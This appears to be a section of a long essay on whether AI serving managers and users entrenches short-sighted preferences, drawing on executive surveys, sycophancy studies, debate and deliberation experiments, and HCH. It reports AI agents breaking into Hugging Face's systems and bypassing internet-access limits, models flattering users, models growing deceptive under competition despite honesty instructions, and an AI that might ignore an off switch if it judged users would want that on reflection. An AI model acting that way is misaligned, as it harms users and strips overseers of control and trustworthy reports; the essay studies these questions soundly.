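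All of these checks depend on a principal who wants them, and a company may not, because they cost money and can show that a target it has publicly met was the wrong one. He et al. recommend that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review alongside goals for output. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for whole batches of changes or for the system, so that at least one person has a reason to check the combined effect. Catalini et al. doubt that companies will do enough on their own, because a company that uses unverified work keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They want liability rules that make the company pay for the harm, whether or not it faces pressure from competitors.

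Support desk managers who expect to be there in three years might pay for a yearly test of how hard the product is to repair, because harder repairs would eventually reduce renewals. They would have less reason to pay for a study of how two years of lock-ins have affected their customers. The customers might want that study, but they don't have the records to do it or the authority to order it.

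## Surveys, experiments and cases on what principals choose

Neither perfect verification nor a perfectly loyal AI would stop support desk managers who know what the lock-ins do and like them anyway. How much this matters depends on how often real principals choose the short-run gain when they can see the trade-off, and why.

### Four reasons to approve a lock-in

Short-termism means giving later consequences less weight than one would on reflection, or than those affected would want. Suppose again that the lock-ins earn the company 10 this quarter and cost it 30 later. One manager might approve them because nobody has mentioned the 30. Another knows about it and sincerely plans in January to refuse, but gives in out of weakness of will when the quarter looks bad in March. A third discounts the future and would say so at any time of year. A fourth counts the 30 in full but will be fired for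 missing the target, so the problem lies in the manager's incentives.

Weakness of will and discounting look the same on the day of the decision, but asking people in advance is one way to tell them apart. Suppose the weak-willed manager gives full weight to whatever happens this quarter and three tenths of that weight to everything later. In March the lock-ins are worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1, so the manager approves them. A quarter earlier, when both the gain and the cost were still in the future, they were worth 0.3 × (10 − 30) = −6, so the manager would have rejected them. Economists call this pattern present bias. A steady discounter, who gives the cost three tenths of the weight of the gain because it comes so much later, would approve them at either date.

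Suppose being fired would be as bad as a loss of 25 for the manager with the bad incentives. Approving the lock-ins costs the company 20 but keeps the manager from being fired, so the manager comes out 5 ahead even after giving the company's future full weight.

### Executives and the quarterly target

The best-known evidence on managers comes from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), and interviewed 20.

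One question asked executives about a project that would return 16 percent at a company whose investors required 12 percent (its cost of capital). Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 per share, and the project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents per share. If the company would still earn exactly $1.90 after starting the project, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If the project would lower earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59 percent, and the proportion of executives certain to go ahead fell from 45 to 18 percent.

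The question is well designed. The project costs 10 cents in both versions, so the drop must come from the target. The executives were told the return, so ignorance of it can't explain their answers. The project was also worth taking by the company's own standard, so nobody else had to decide how much the future should count. If it paid back after one year, 100 invested would return 116, which is worth about 103.6 today at 12 percent, so turning it down would lose about 3.6 in value.

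About 80 percent of the executives also said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to hit a target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if it sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent said they would change their accounting assumptions. One CFO explained that auditors can second-guess accounting policies but can't readily challenge real business decisions. The survey also took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so executives may have been readier to admit to a delayed project than to an accounting trick. But if the CFO's explanation is right, closer checks on the accounts pushed managers toward a more expensive way of hitting the same number.

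Seventy-eight percent of the executives said they would give up value to make earnings smoother, with 52 percent willing to make a small sacrifice, 24 percent a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. One company that made an unexpected $400 million gain on a sale paid for financial contracts that spread the gain over ten quarters, at $40 million a quarter. The survey doesn't measure how steeply executives discount the future, but the small share willing to make a large sacrifice makes the one-tenth weight in the earlier extension of Neth's example seem too steep a discount for a typical executive. In that extension, perfect verification left the company better off than it started if the weight was above a quarter.

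Few of the executives said they do this for bonuses. More than three quarters cited the manager's reputation outside the company, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." They also feared that investors would take a small miss as a sign of bigger hidden problems. Many CFOs disliked giving analysts earnings forecasts and then having to meet them, but called it a "necessary evil". Graham and colleagues conclude that the executives might be making the best choice open to them, given how severely the market reacts.

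That points to incentives, though executives who sacrifice value have an obvious reason to blame the market. The answers were also hypothetical, and only about one in ten people contacted responded.

### Are companies short-termist overall?

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) claim in a companion paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the time did. In *Earnings Quality*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012) report a survey of 169 CFOs that puts the share of firms that manage their earnings at about 20 percent. This finding is narrower, because a company can manage its reported earnings without giving up a good project.

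Other scholars doubt that these effects are large across the whole economy. *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (Roe, 2022) reports that total corporate spending on research has been growing faster than the economy. It should be falling, or at least lagging, if the stock market made companies cut research. Capital spending has declined, but *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* reports a sharper decline in other developed countries than in the United States, where companies are unusually exposed to the stock market. An article in Business Law Today, drawn from the introduction to Roe's book, points out that in 2020 investors valued Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft at several trillion dollars. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), the economist Steven Kaplan adds that critics have accused companies of short-termism for decades, and that corporate profits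 should have suffered by now if the critics were right.

These are good arguments against the idea that investors always penalize companies for being patient, but they don't contradict the survey. Total research spending can grow while many companies put off worthwhile projects near the end of a bad quarter, and Roe accepts that one can still ask whether it is growing fast enough. Five huge successes are also weak evidence about an ordinary company that is about to miss its target by ten cents. Both sides could be right if the sacrifices are common but mostly small, which is roughly what the executives reported.

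In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, Roe (2022) also argues that longer horizons would have little or no effect on problems such as climate change, which people often blame on short horizons. A company that expects to exist for another century can still profit from polluting if most of the damage falls on other people. Likewise, if customers bear the whole cost of the support desk's lock-ins, the company's own account is 10 − 0, and even a perfectly patient manager would approve them. Some of what looks like short-termism is indifference to others, and teaching managers to be patient wouldn't fix that.

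### Users and flattering advice

The principal can also be an ordinary person asking an AI for advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of AI sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. They first tested 11 AI models, which endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than people did. The models also took the user's side in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

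They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined being the person at fault, and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

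| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng and colleagues published a version of this work in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

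People preferred the AI that made them less willing to repair a relationship, but they may not have known what they were choosing. Participants who talked to the flattering AI described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who talked to the critical one. They gave their ratings before the researchers explained that they had assigned the AI its stance. The results therefore fit the explanation that participants didn't notice the flattery at least as well as the explanation that they liked it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, as happens when a friend's praise turns out to be insincere, but they didn't test this.

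The design raises other doubts. In the second experiment, the comparison AI was told to treat people's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have preferred the flattering AI partly because they disliked being condemned. They might have preferred a balanced adviser to either one. Nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, so a participant who felt more in the right wasn't necessarily mistaken. The experiment also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not whether they later apologized.

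Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that an exchange could weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. Its estimates imply that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Actual distortion was less common. Software development made up around 40 percent of use and carried very little of this risk.

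At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,300 would mean roughly 76,000 severe cases daily. Ordinary flattery of the kind Cheng and colleagues studied could be far more common and still not count as severe.

### An update that users liked

Developers choose on behalf of such users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

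OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI didn't know about some of the problem before the launch. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so nobody had measured how much it had increased. The company also admits it hadn't fully recognized how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

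OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had research under way on emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But the model did well in the standard tests, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' comments. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

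So OpenAI overrode a vague warning that it could have followed up, rather than knowingly accepting a harm for the sake of engagement. It had worried about flattery for some time and could have built a test for it. This resembles the case of the managers who had the complaint log but never read it, where it's hard to separate ignorance from preference.

The quick reversal is some evidence that ignorance played a large part. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, had seen enough by Sunday to change the model's instructions, and began restoring the old version on Monday. But Cheng and colleagues mention that the update had drawn a public backlash, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have reversed it too. OpenAI also wrote both accounts, and an oversight is less embarrassing to admit than a decision to flatter people for profit.

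Afterward, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgments, even when user trials look good. This is a sensible guard against weakness of will because it sets the rule before anyone sees attractive user ratings.

### Competing for an audience

Competition makes pleasing people more valuable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over audiences in three simulated settings. In all three, the models became more successful and also behaved more often in ways that most people would object to.

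| Setting | Gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Running for election | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Posting on social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, promotion of harmful behavior up 16.3% |

The percentages don't show how common the bad behavior was. An increase of 188.6 percent means almost three times as much disinformation, which could still be a small amount if there was little to begin with.

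The increases appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Training for approval is already known to make models less truthful in some cases, but here the principal clearly asks for the truth and then rewards something else. A seller who gives that instruction and checks only the sales figures could be unaware of the problem. A seller who also reads the advertisements has to choose between honesty and about 6 percent of sales. El and Zou's rough estimate of this tradeoff comes from a simulation, in which no real company had to make the choice.

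### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In 2026 two leading AI developers faced decisions of this sort, with far more at stake. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world could end up less safe.

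The argument may well be correct, in which case the decision isn't short-termist. But a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals would make the same argument, and the public evidence fits both readings. Either way, the company had pledged to accept a short-run loss, and it withdrew that pledge when competition made the loss more likely to matter.

OpenAI made the opposite choice later that year. In July, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. In September, OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access,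 according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

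A delayed release costs money and gives competitors time, so these decisions count against the view that developers always take the short-run gain. They also weaken the excuse that competition leaves them no choice. Anthropic says it paused some riskier training for several weeks that summer, after it had dropped its pledge.

But the pauses don't tell us much about how far ahead developers look. Most of them followed incidents, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation within months, so a developer that cared only about the next year might have paused too. The lock-ins are a harder test because they cause no incident, and customers become only a little unhappier, long after managers have reported a good quarter.

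### When a preference counts as drift

A critic might object that much of this evidence only shows people wanting things that researchers disapprove of. If the managers want a good quarter, for example, their score hasn't drifted from their goal.

This is right in some cases. Someone who has had a bad day and wants an AI to take their side, knowing that it will, gets what they want. Giving less weight to later costs isn't always a mistake either. At a 12 percent cost of capital, a cost of 30 due in ten years is worth about 9.7 today, so lock-ins that earn 10 now are a defensible bargain for the company. If the same cost is due in two years, it is worth 23.9 today, and the bargain is bad. An outsider who objects to both deals disagrees with the company about values and should say so.

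The objection is much weaker when the choice fails the principal's own standard. The executives in the survey turned down a project that was worth accepting at their company's cost of capital. They were also working for shareholders, who were worse off even if the executives were happy with the result. People usually ask for advice about a quarrel because they want an outside view, and flattery doesn't give them one, however much they enjoy it. OpenAI's update went against the company's own Model Spec.

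That leaves cases like the lock-ins that harm only customers and conflict with none of the company's own goals. Calling the result drift requires an argument about what the company owes its customers.

### What better information could change

Ignorance of the later cost of 30 is the easy case to fix, because a debate or an honest AI can point the cost out. Some apparent discounting is also ignorance. A manager might count the cost as 9 because they think it has only a 30 percent chance of happening. Good evidence that it is certain would raise the figure to 30 and reverse the decision. The same evidence would have no effect on a manager who already believes the cost is certain but gives it only three tenths of its full weight.

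For a weak-willed manager, the timing of the information matters. By March, the manager already knows how much the lock-ins will cost, so another report adds nothing. In January, the same report could lead the manager to set a rule that any two-year contract needs the board's approval. A record of how often past January plans had collapsed in March might be even more persuasive. The information only helps if the manager then gives up some freedom to decide later, and people can take such promises back, as Anthropic's pledge shows.

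More information could help if it goes to the people who would do the firing. A manager who is afraid of being fired already counts the 30 in full, so telling that manager more achieves nothing. CFOs told Graham and colleagues that the market reacts less harshly to a miss when the company can show that it came from accounting entries and not from lower sales, or when other signs of performance are good. If investors could verify that this quarter was weak because the company had turned down a bad deal, they might punish the miss less. Once the manager loses less than 20 from being fired, or from whatever replaces it, refusing the lock-ins becomes the better choice for the manager too. This only works if the investors care what happens after the quarter ends, and some of them may plan to sell their shares before then.

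## Arguments and experiments on whether reflection would correct short-termism

Another report on the harm from the lock-ins won't change the mind of a manager who already knows about it and discounts it. Supporters of debate and amplification, however, want to train AI systems on the judgment a person would reach after long, well-assisted thought. If that person would reject the lock-ins, training on their judgment would correct the managers' preferences as well as their factual mistakes.

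### A person consulting copies of themselves

The most precise version of this idea is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which Paul Christiano described in 2016. He imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult such a machine. So when Hugh asks it something, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies, and so on.

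Suppose a manager has an hour to decide about the lock-ins and can ask ten questions, each to a separate copy of themselves. Each copy also has an hour and can question ten more copies, down to three levels of copies. This gives the manager 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 hours of extra thought. One copy could estimate how many customers will want to leave early, another could imagine being one of them, and another could look through the manager's past decisions for similar deals that went badly.

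HCH is a definition that no one can build. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Amplification approximates HCH, but the resulting system can't be more capable than the learning method used to train it.

In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano said that success would mean supervisor AIs helping people evaluate a sample of a planning AI's decisions so well that any action the planner knew we "wouldn't like on reflection" would predictably earn a low reward. The AI would then learn to avoid lock-ins that its managers enjoy today but would reject on reflection. Christiano thought this was most likely to fail because the evaluations were poor or because the AI earned high rewards so that it could pursue its own aims later. The plan would fail in a different way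 if the principal didn't want the AI judged by the reflective standard.

The best argument that reflection could change preferences is that the weight people give the future isn't fixed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a man who knows that $10,000 would save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to donate the money instead, even though he had learned no new fact. Similarly, a manager who thinks of the 30 as next year's problem might feel differently after reading fifty letters from customers who can't cancel.

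Copies can also ask questions about values, such as whether the manager would accept these terms as a customer. In a debate, the opposing side has an incentive to ask such questions. It could point out that the manager turned down a similar deal last year and ask what has changed. The proofs about debate don't rule out that these questions would change the manager's mind, but they don't predict it either, because they take the judge's answers as given.

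*Coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, means working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and acting where those wishes agree. HCH starts from one person as they are now, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal includes everyone and lets them change. Unlike HCH, which specifies who asks whom, it doesn't supply a working procedure. If the lock-ins harm only customers, a tree of 1,110 managers may contain nobody who minds, but an extrapolation of everyone's wishes would include the customers' wishes.

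### What the copies would tell each manager

HCH works best for the manager who hasn't heard about the later cost, because some copy will ask what happens when the contracts expire.

The weak-willed manager is harder to help, because the result depends on when the copying happens. This manager would put the value of the lock-ins at −6 in January and at 1 in March. Copies made in March face the same bad quarter and feel the same temptation, so a thousand of them could all arrive at 1. They might notice that this conflicts with the −6 they would have given in January. But HCH has no rule that favors the January judgment, so the manager has to decide which one to trust.

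Someone who always gives a harm two years away three tenths of its full weight is consistent, so reflection would reveal no such conflict, and the copies may all endorse the discount. Whether they would depends on where the discount came from. If the manager had never pictured the unhappy customers, an hour of picturing them could raise the weight, but a manager who has already pictured them and still cares more about this year has no mistake left to correct.

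The executive who will lose their job for missing the target may accept every argument and still act as before, because refusing the lock-ins leaves the company 20 better off but the executive 25 worse off. The copies will say to refuse if the executive asks what is best for the company, but to approve if the executive asks what to do. More thought only makes this conflict clearer, and the AI's behavior will depend on which question its trainers chose.

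### Who installs the reflective standard

The judgment people would reach after reflection has no effect until someone uses it as the training signal. Managers decide whether to do so as they would any other business decision, based on the preferences they have before reflecting.

Suppose a group of managers who are steady discounters expects to make 100 decisions next year. In 20 of them, reflection would reveal a fact they had missed, and acting on it would gain them 2 units per decision by their present weights. In 30 others, reflection would make them count later costs in full and turn down deals like the lock-ins, losing them 1 unit per decision by the same weights. An AI trained on the full reflective verdict is worth 40 − 30 = 10 units to them, so they would rather have it than nothing. An AI that corrects their facts but leaves their weights alone is worth 40. If developers offer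 both, the managers will buy the second and remain short-sighted.

A weak-willed manager might choose the full version if the choice comes early enough. In January, avoiding the lock-ins is worth 6 to this manager, who therefore has a good reason to train the AI on reflective judgments. By March, switching back is worth 1, so the arrangement will last only if the manager can't change the setting alone, for instance because the board controls it. The executive who fears dismissal would find any such AI attractive only if the terms of the job changed first.

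Christiano answered part of this in an online exchange with Wei Dai and others. He used "preferences-on-reflection" to mean a person's actual preferences, whatever the right account of those turns out to be, so by definition people would prefer an AI that satisfies them to any other AI. But he granted that any particular process of reflection could fail to capture these preferences, for example if the reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to what the person values now. A company can only adopt a particular process, so the managers can turn down every process on offer without contradicting themselves.

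In the same exchange, Dai argued that people make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals, so an AI that defers too closely to its user's judgment will do worse than one that understands the user's goals and plans for the long term. He also suggested that people might, on reflection, want to give the long term much more weight than they do now. If so, an AI that faithfully serves their present priorities would give up something they would later miss.

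### Several idealized selves and no umpire

Appealing to reflection assumes that there is a definite answer to what a person would conclude. Carlsmith has been drawn to the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealized version of them would value, but he has also described what troubles him about it. People have a jumble of feelings, habits and principles rather than a set of goals written down somewhere in the brain. An idealization has to make these coherent. There are many ways to do this, and the result depends on which one is used.

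He considers three ways to pick the right procedure. The first is to find one that is best regardless of the person's attitudes, such as giving them full information. But full information doesn't determine how to settle a conflict between two things the person cares about, and the order in which they learn things could affect where they end up. The second is to use whatever procedure the person now endorses. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about anything else, and this option implies that they can't be wrong about it. The third is to use the procedure that the idealized person would endorse, which is circular, since someone brainwashed by a procedure may well approve of it.

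One of his examples involves a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would convert them too. They would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Similarly, a manager could choose to spend a year among customers or a year among investors, and either might leave the manager sure that it had been the right education.

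Carlsmith also replies to his own worry by suggesting that the various idealized selves may agree about enough. In the lock-in example, the lock-ins are worth 10 − 30w to a manager who gives later costs a weight of w, so the manager approves them if w is below one third. Suppose every plausible process of reflection leaves the manager with a weight somewhere between 0.2 and 1. Some of the resulting selves will approve the lock-ins and some won't. But if the later cost were 300 instead of 30, only a weight below one thirtieth would justify the lock-ins, so all of the selves would reject them. Reflection can therefore settle such extreme cases even when nobody can say which kind of reflection is right.

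He ends up treating idealized selves as advisers. Even if they all agreed, the person would still have to decide whether to follow their advice. One reader agreed that reflection can greatly help people who are unsure of their values, but pointed out that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a process they don't understand well. The managers are in this second group, although their conviction is only that good quarterly results matter.

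### Judgment in strange conditions

Wei Dai's best-known objection is that the people doing the reflecting may not judge reliably. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason to think that human values are different. People formed their values in ordinary lives, so if AI systems suddenly gave them great power or put them in very unfamiliar situations, their moral judgments might become close to random, even if nobody intended harm.

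HCH is itself an unfamiliar situation, since each copy of the person answers a fragment of a question for someone it will never meet. A persuasive error can also travel up the tree. Keeping the questions short gives a single message less room to mislead, but a short question can't convey what it is like to be stuck in a contract for a year. Christiano acknowledged that, in general, the more guarded the person is, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests and the less it can do.

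The judges in the step-by-step judging experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe gave unreliable verdicts, which adds to this worry. But those judges were different people, and copies of one person might at least apply the same standards.

Dai's objection matters more when a decision needs more reflection. Carlsmith says he trusts an imagined version of himself that has unlimited time and patience but is no cleverer than he is, and that his trust fades as the imagined version becomes more alien. Rejecting the lock-ins might take only a week away from the office and some conversations with customers, which ordinary human judgment can handle. It is less clear that ordinary judgment could handle a question about how AI systems should reshape an economy over a century.

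### The charge of paternalism

Most people would resent a human assistant who refused their requests on the grounds that they would want something else if they thought harder. An AI that followed the managers' reflective judgment could refuse the lock-ins on the same grounds.

The problem is worst when it affects people's control of the AI. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. In the exchange with Dai and others, Christiano said that notions like "remaining in control" should also be read as what the person would mean on reflection. One participant replied that such an AI might keep running when its user pressed the off switch, if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the user would want this on reflection. Christiano thought that people would, on reflection, prefer a corrigible AI, and that a well-calibrated AI that chose not to be corrigible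 would be right on average, but the user couldn't tell whether it was right.

In a milder arrangement, the AI would tell the managers that on reflection they would probably regret the lock-ins, explain why, and leave the decision to them. This respects their authority but does not change the steady discounter's preferences.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when other people are harmed. It is paternalistic to stop someone, for their own good, from harming themselves, but not to stop a company from trapping its customers. In the company's case, the AI needs some authority other than the managers, such as a consumer protection law, rather than a theory of what the managers would want on reflection, because reflection can't provide that authority.

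### Debates with people who have already made up their minds

Experiments can test whether debate changes the minds of people with firm beliefs, though they can't test HCH. The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 participants, 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 skeptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, and could question the AI debaters.

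Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2 to 71.1 percent among people with mainstream views and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among skeptics. The gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points in the paper's summary are debate's leads over consultancy, and the smaller one may be due to chance. About half of the larger lead arose because the single consultant made people with mainstream views less accurate. People in that group switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions and 8.6 percent of debates.

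So debate corrected some judges who started out wrong and misled few who started out right. Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were less likely to change it. After a debate, 33.3 percent of those who were very sure of their wrong answer switched, compared with 61.5 percent of those who had little confidence in it.

People may also correct an answer without correcting the belief behind it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by showing people a debate about one question and then asking them a different question on the same topic. Someone who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners had really existed, for example, should have done better on a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it. The researchers couldn't distinguish the later figure from guessing, but its plausible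 range was 49 to 67 percent, so there may have been a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Discussing the debate in groups afterwards didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

More worryingly, AI judges with implanted beliefs became more set in their views after reading a debate. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general view of each topic. When the copies judged in panels of three, reading a debate raised accuracy from 91.2 to 97.1 percent for those with true views and lowered it from 10.9 to 3.9 percent for those with false views, though both groups read the same arguments. The models may only have been playing the role they were given, but a company that used AI copies of its managers to reflect on their behalf would also be relying on models told what to believe.

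These experiments all concern facts, so they can't show whether debate changes how much people care about next year.

### Deliberation on questions of policy

Studies of deliberation come closer, because participants say what they want done. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The poll is a modest, real version of reflective idealization, meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

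Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used four such polls as a standard for judging the influence of AI. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models and compared the changes in opinion with those in the polls. The 65 proposals covered topics such as taxes, voting and energy. About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. A control group that talked to the AI about travel showed no such pattern.

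Another difference is that the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while the AI conversations left it about the same. People in the polls met others who disagreed with them, while people in the experiment talked only to an AI. For the lock-ins, this is roughly the difference between managers who think about their customers with an AI's help and managers who have to meet those customers in person.

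Hewitt and colleagues chose polls as a standard because people who disagree about policy may still agree that the process is fair. They warn that similar results don't show that the AI changed minds in the same way, and they advise against training models to match the polls. A model trained to match them would optimize a proxy for good deliberation.

Participants in the polls may have changed their opinions partly from a tendency to agree with the group, and not only in response to reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polling events, found that the support others expressed in the discussion strongly predicted how participants changed their opinions. The effect was larger when speakers justified their arguments well, which suggests that reasons also mattered.

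AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared groups whose members first reflected with an AI's guidance to groups in two other conditions. Opinions moved in the same general direction in all three, which suggests that the AI didn't steer people. During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points after AI guidance, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other conditions. The study rightly doesn't treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself, since opinions can converge because people understood each other or because the holdouts gave up.

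The participants' own impressions cannot settle the matter either. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated AI-run discussions as highly as human-run ones and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is reassuring about the experience, but people may not notice influence that works by means other than pressure.

### An AI that out-argues champions

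*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with almost 19,000 text conversations, that clarified how much influence is possible. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

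The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. After eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said, the debaters still trailed by about four points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Before that, its messages had averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters.

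The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones did.

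This experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody was there to answer the AI, so the result doesn't count directly against debate. Kenton and colleagues had met the same problem of volume with an AI judge, and their debate training worked only with a strict word limit on the critic. The result is more troubling for any plan in which one AI guides a person's reflection. If a manager spends an evening with such an AI and comes away caring about 2028, she may have thought hard about it, or she may have stopped resisting after 37 claims in a row.

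Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is no longer detectable. A training signal collected on the day of the conversation would have recorded the full 12.9 points as people's considered view. The fading doesn't prove that the change was shallow, since people also forget good arguments.

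### How to tell better thinking from a changed mind

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists existing measures of the quality of deliberation, including how well people justify their positions, how much they learn and how much more coherent their preferences become. All of these could rise while an adviser steers the outcome. A manager could learn a lot and form coherent preferences, yet still adopt the adviser's view of how much the future matters.

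Carlsmith mentions a better test, which counts against a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its message was. The test isn't decisive, because people also grow attached to whatever town they are born in, and few would call that manipulation. But an experimenter can apply it by randomly choosing which side the adviser argues for.

For short-termism, the experiment could start by asking managers how large a cost in two years would make them refuse a gain of 10 today. A manager who answers 33 gives the later cost about 0.3 times the weight of the gain today. Half the managers would then reflect for some weeks with an AI that argues for patience, and the other half with one that argues for prioritizing this quarter. A separate quiz would check what they know about the consequences, so that researchers don't mistake new knowledge for new values.

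If the managers with the patient adviser ended up at 0.8 and the others at 0.2, the adviser would have determined the result. If the groups ended up at 0.65 and 0.6, reflection would have led both to nearly the same place from opposite directions. That would be much better evidence of a considered judgment, though still not proof. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested had very similar effects on people's views, so two AI advisers might share a slant that no comparison between them would reveal. Giving some managers human advisers would help check this.

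The experimenters should also tell the managers afterwards which adviser they had, and question them again six months later using new cases, such as a maintenance budget. None of the experiments described here measured how much weight people give to later consequences, so nobody knows what such a study would find. If the managers' weights had fallen back to 0.3 after six months, the company would have two sets of answers it could use to train its support AI, and the managers choosing between them would be discounting the future again.

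## Scenario arguments about obedient AI serving short-sighted or competing principals

Suppose the company trains its support AI on what the managers want now, and both remedies work. The managers can check everything the AI does, and the AI sincerely wants what they want. Nobody has observed a company like this, so arguments about what it would do rely on scenarios. Most of these scenarios add competitors whose AI systems are just as obedient.

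### The production web

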